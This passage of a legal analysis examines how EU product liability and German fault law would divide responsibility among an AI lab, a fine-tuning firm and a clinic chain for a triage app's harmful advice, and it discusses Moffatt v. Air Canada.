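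Both defences resemble the third of the four questions, whether the risk that a party created is the one that came about. But liability under the Directive does not depend on whether that party was careless, so the manufacturer of a defective product cannot argue in its defence that it took a permitted risk.

The lab could use the component maker's defence if its model was sound and the clinic chain's prompt made the app dangerous, because the prompt would count as part of the app's design. The prompt would not be one of the "instructions" in Article 11, which are those given to the component's maker, such as an order for a model that rarely recommends hospital.

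The firm's position is harder, because in the invented tests its fine-tuning and the chain's prompt did most of their harm in combination. The Directive does not say whether a defect is "attributable" to the app's design when the design was only one of two causes. The firm has the burden of proof, so it loses the defence if the court cannot decide. But the patient would first have to show that the firm's model was itself defective.

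A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This defence depends on what was knowable, so a firm can't rely on it just because it never read the research on fine-tuning. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

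Intervening acts matter much less here than under German criminal law. Under Article 13, another person's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect also helped cause the damage. Suppose a former employee logs in with an old password and rewrites the clinic chain's system prompt to hurt patients. If leaving that password active made the app defective, the chain would still owe full compensation. The patient's own fault, however, can reduce her claim.

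### What counts as a "part" of a neural network

The modifier's defence is easier to prove for a machine than for a fine-tuned model. A company that fits new seats in an old van can show that the brakes failed and that it never touched them. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, and no group of weights is a separate part for recognising heart attacks, as brakes are for stopping a van.

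If "part" means a physical piece, a firm that fully fine-tunes a model can almost never use the defence. A firm that uses LoRA could argue that it left the base model untouched, because the original weights stay frozen. That would be a poor reason to excuse it, since the add-on file changes how the whole model answers. It would also be odd for the firm to lose the defence by merging the file into the weights, since merging doesn't change the model's replies.

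Zhang argues that fine-tuning restructures a model's behaviour and risks, rather than just using abilities the model already had. This supports treating the fine-tuned model as a new whole. But fine-tuning does not necessarily affect every ability. Cao and colleagues found that models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally after fine-tuning had weakened their refusals.

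A court could instead treat a kind of behaviour as the relevant part and use paired testing to see whether the fine-tuning affected it. Suppose the lab's model and the firm's version each give dangerous answers to 5 of the same 1,000 messages. If both repeatedly fail on the same five, the firm has good evidence that it inherited the weakness. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, the fine-tuning removed five failures and introduced five new ones, even though the totals are equal.

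This reading fits the purpose of the defence better, but the result may depend on how narrowly the court describes the behaviour. Fine-tuning might make advice about strokes worse while leaving advice about chest pain unchanged. "Emergency triage" would then be an affected part, but "chest pain" would not. The court should describe the behaviour in terms of the defect that injured the patient, in this case advice about symptoms like hers.

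The defence is also difficult to use when fine-tuning makes an existing weakness somewhat worse, as it often does. If the lab's model misses 4 per cent of heart attacks and the firm's version misses those and another 2 per cent, two-thirds of its failures were already in the lab's model. The firm still could not show that its modification left this behaviour unaffected, and the defence cannot partly succeed. The firm would owe the patient full compensation and could then try to recover some of the money from the lab.

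No court has ruled on the question because the Directive does not yet apply. The behavioural reading seems preferable as long as the modifier has to prove its case. A firm that kept no copy of the base model could not then use the defence.

### One definition of substantial modification for both laws

Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and the Directive to share one definition of substantial modification, so that whoever becomes a new provider under the Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the Directive. The Directive refers to product safety law for its threshold, which could mean either of two EU laws. The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products, though it is debatable whether that includes software sold on its own. The AI Act covers AI specifically, and Hacker and Holweg argue that the more specific law should prevail. Otherwise, whether a modification counts as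 substantial could depend on whether it is made to a talking toy or an app.

This is a persuasive reason to hold a company liable for injuries if it changed a system so much that it must take over the safety duties. It is a much less convincing reason to conclude that a company with no new duties under the Act has made no substantial modification.

The Act's definition of substantial modification depends on what a system's original conformity assessment covered, and only high-risk systems need such an assessment. The definition therefore gives no clear answer for an adult companion chatbot retrained to keep lonely users talking. The Commission's test for models is based mainly on computing power, and the health-technology firm's 0.01 per cent is far below the one-third threshold, whether or not its training made the model dangerous. Teichmann describes the point at which a fine-tuner becomes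 a provider as one of the Act's most significant grey areas. Using the Act's definition for product liability would bring that uncertainty into compensation claims.

The risk review that Hacker and Holweg propose would avoid the worst results. Under it, a new system prompt would count as a substantial modification only if it introduced a major risk. But courts cannot assume that lawmakers will adopt this test. Where the AI Act has no suitable threshold, courts would do better to use the Directive's own fallback, which is based directly on whether the modification increased the risk.

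### Proving the defect and sharing the cost

The patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence they hold, subject to protection for trade secrets. She could seek the system prompt and logs from the chain, and test results and saved models from the firm.

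This duty applies only to defendants. If she sues the clinic chain alone, it cannot hand over the lab's records, so she has a reason to sue all three companies. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.

Article 10 also contains a version of the protective-purpose test. A court must presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered". Breaking rules on testing medical software could trigger this presumption, but skipping a privacy review would not.

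Two further presumptions help the patient with complex products. If the app was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut every presumption. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

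These presumptions do little to divide responsibility among the three companies, because presuming that the clinic chain's app was defective does not establish that the lab's model was defective too.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover all of it from any one of them, and no contract can limit her claim. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the others, but the Directive leaves each company's share to national law. The companies would therefore reopen the dispute over the combined effect of the fine-tuning and the prompt, but not at the patient's expense.

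A contract can block some of these later claims. Suppose the chain pays the patient €200,000 and national law would make the firm bear half. The chain could normally recover €100,000 from the firm, but it could recover nothing if it had agreed to waive its claim and the firm was a small enterprise when it put its model on the market. This rule protects small software makers from ruin, but it also means that the company whose careless training caused the defect may pay nothing.

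### German fault liability and the AI Act

Victims can claim under national fault law for harms the Directive doesn't cover, and also for injuries that it does. Germany's Civil Code offers two main claims. Section 823(1) covers carelessly injuring someone's body, health, property or similar rights. Section 823(2) gives damages for the culpable breach of a law, but only if that law was meant to protect the victim.

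Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act clearly qualifies as a protective law, because its first recital states the aim of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. They rely on a 2023 case against Mercedes-Benz, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an EU regulation protected the specific interests of individuals as well as the public.

That test concerns particular provisions, so a general aim in the first recital cannot settle it for the whole Act. Taking the duties one at a time gives different results:

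| Duty under the AI Act | Whom it mainly protects | Use to the heart-attack patient |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the risks of a high-risk system and allow human oversight | People whom the system affects | Strong, once the duty applies |
| Inform companies that build on a model | Those companies and, indirectly, their customers | Arguable if the missing information concerned emergencies |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | People who might be misled | Only if she trusted the advice because she thought a nurse had written it |
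| Keep technical documents for the authorities | The public, through supervision | Weak |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Authors and other rights holders | None |

The Act's timetable limits this route further, because the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. Even after they start, section 823(2) would be of little use to a claimant against the health-technology firm, which has almost no duties under the Act to breach.

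She would need section 823(1) and the general duty of care instead. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the Act as a guide to that duty, even for systems that are not high-risk, because many of its rules reflect good industry practice. Feng is more cautious and gives the Act's duties only "restricted indicative value". A company that meets all of them may, in some circumstances, still have done too little. The lack of a duty to retest under the Act would therefore not make it reasonable for a fine-tuner to skip the test.

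### Feng's account of the duty of care

Feng argues that the fault of a company running a generative model lies in failing to prevent a danger it could control, since the company does not itself write the infringing text. German courts developed similar reasoning for internet companies. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act against defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them.

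Feng argues that a company offering an AI system to users should normally have to act when a rights holder or trusted third party reports an infringement, or when the infringement is obvious. Feng says higher-risk systems, such as the Ultraman platform, need active checks. A regional court in Kiel went further and held the operator of an automated business-information portal directly liable for false statements about a company, without any prior notice. Feng considers this too strict because it could force providers to monitor every output.

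Feng would give much lighter duties to developers that supply models to businesses or release them openly. These developers would not have to learn of particular infringements or install output filters, even if victims notify them. The business customer chooses the system's purpose, so it can foresee what will go wrong better than the developer can.

This is reasonable for open weights, where the developer cannot change its customers' copies. It is harder to accept for hosted models. If ten clinics report the same dangerous answer to the developer, it may be able to correct the problem for everyone, while each clinic can only fix its own app.

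Feng's proposal concerns copyright and personality rights. A duty that begins with a complaint, as under China's safe harbour, comes too late to prevent a physical injury. The duty of care for a triage app has to include testing before release, which is closer to the active checks that Feng reserves for riskier systems.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. According to Feng, the draft would have let courts presume that a company's fault led to an AI system's output, or to its failure to produce one. One condition, the protective-purpose test, was that the company had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.

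It would have helped the patient connect the clinic chain's carelessness to the advice she received. But she would still have had to prove which of the three companies was at fault, unless the court presumed that too.

The withdrawal remains controversial. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament that national governments had been very reluctant to proceed and that no agreement was in sight. He said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, had argued in an interview before the debate that fines can punish companies without compensating anyone. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want new liability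 rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari says the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Benifei has the better argument on compensation, because the AI Act contains no general right to damages.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada and purely financial loss

Someone whose only loss from an AI system's mistake is money cannot claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, which covers financial losses only when they result from injury or from damage to property or data. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided under Canadian law by a tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024, is a simple example of such a loss.

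Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to Air Canada's website chatbot, passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

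Air Canada, the deployer, paid, and the tribunal did not need to know who built or trained the model. This is fair under the four questions, because Air Canada invited customers to rely on the chatbot and could have checked its answers against the fare rules. If a supplier had carelessly retrained the model on outdated policies, Air Canada would have had to pursue that supplier separately, probably under their contract.

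Contracts can also make customers bear the loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan does this with losses caused by its AI agent. The Directive's ban on clauses that limit liability would not help those customers, because the ban applies only to claims that the Directive covers. They would have to challenge the terms under contract or consumer law.
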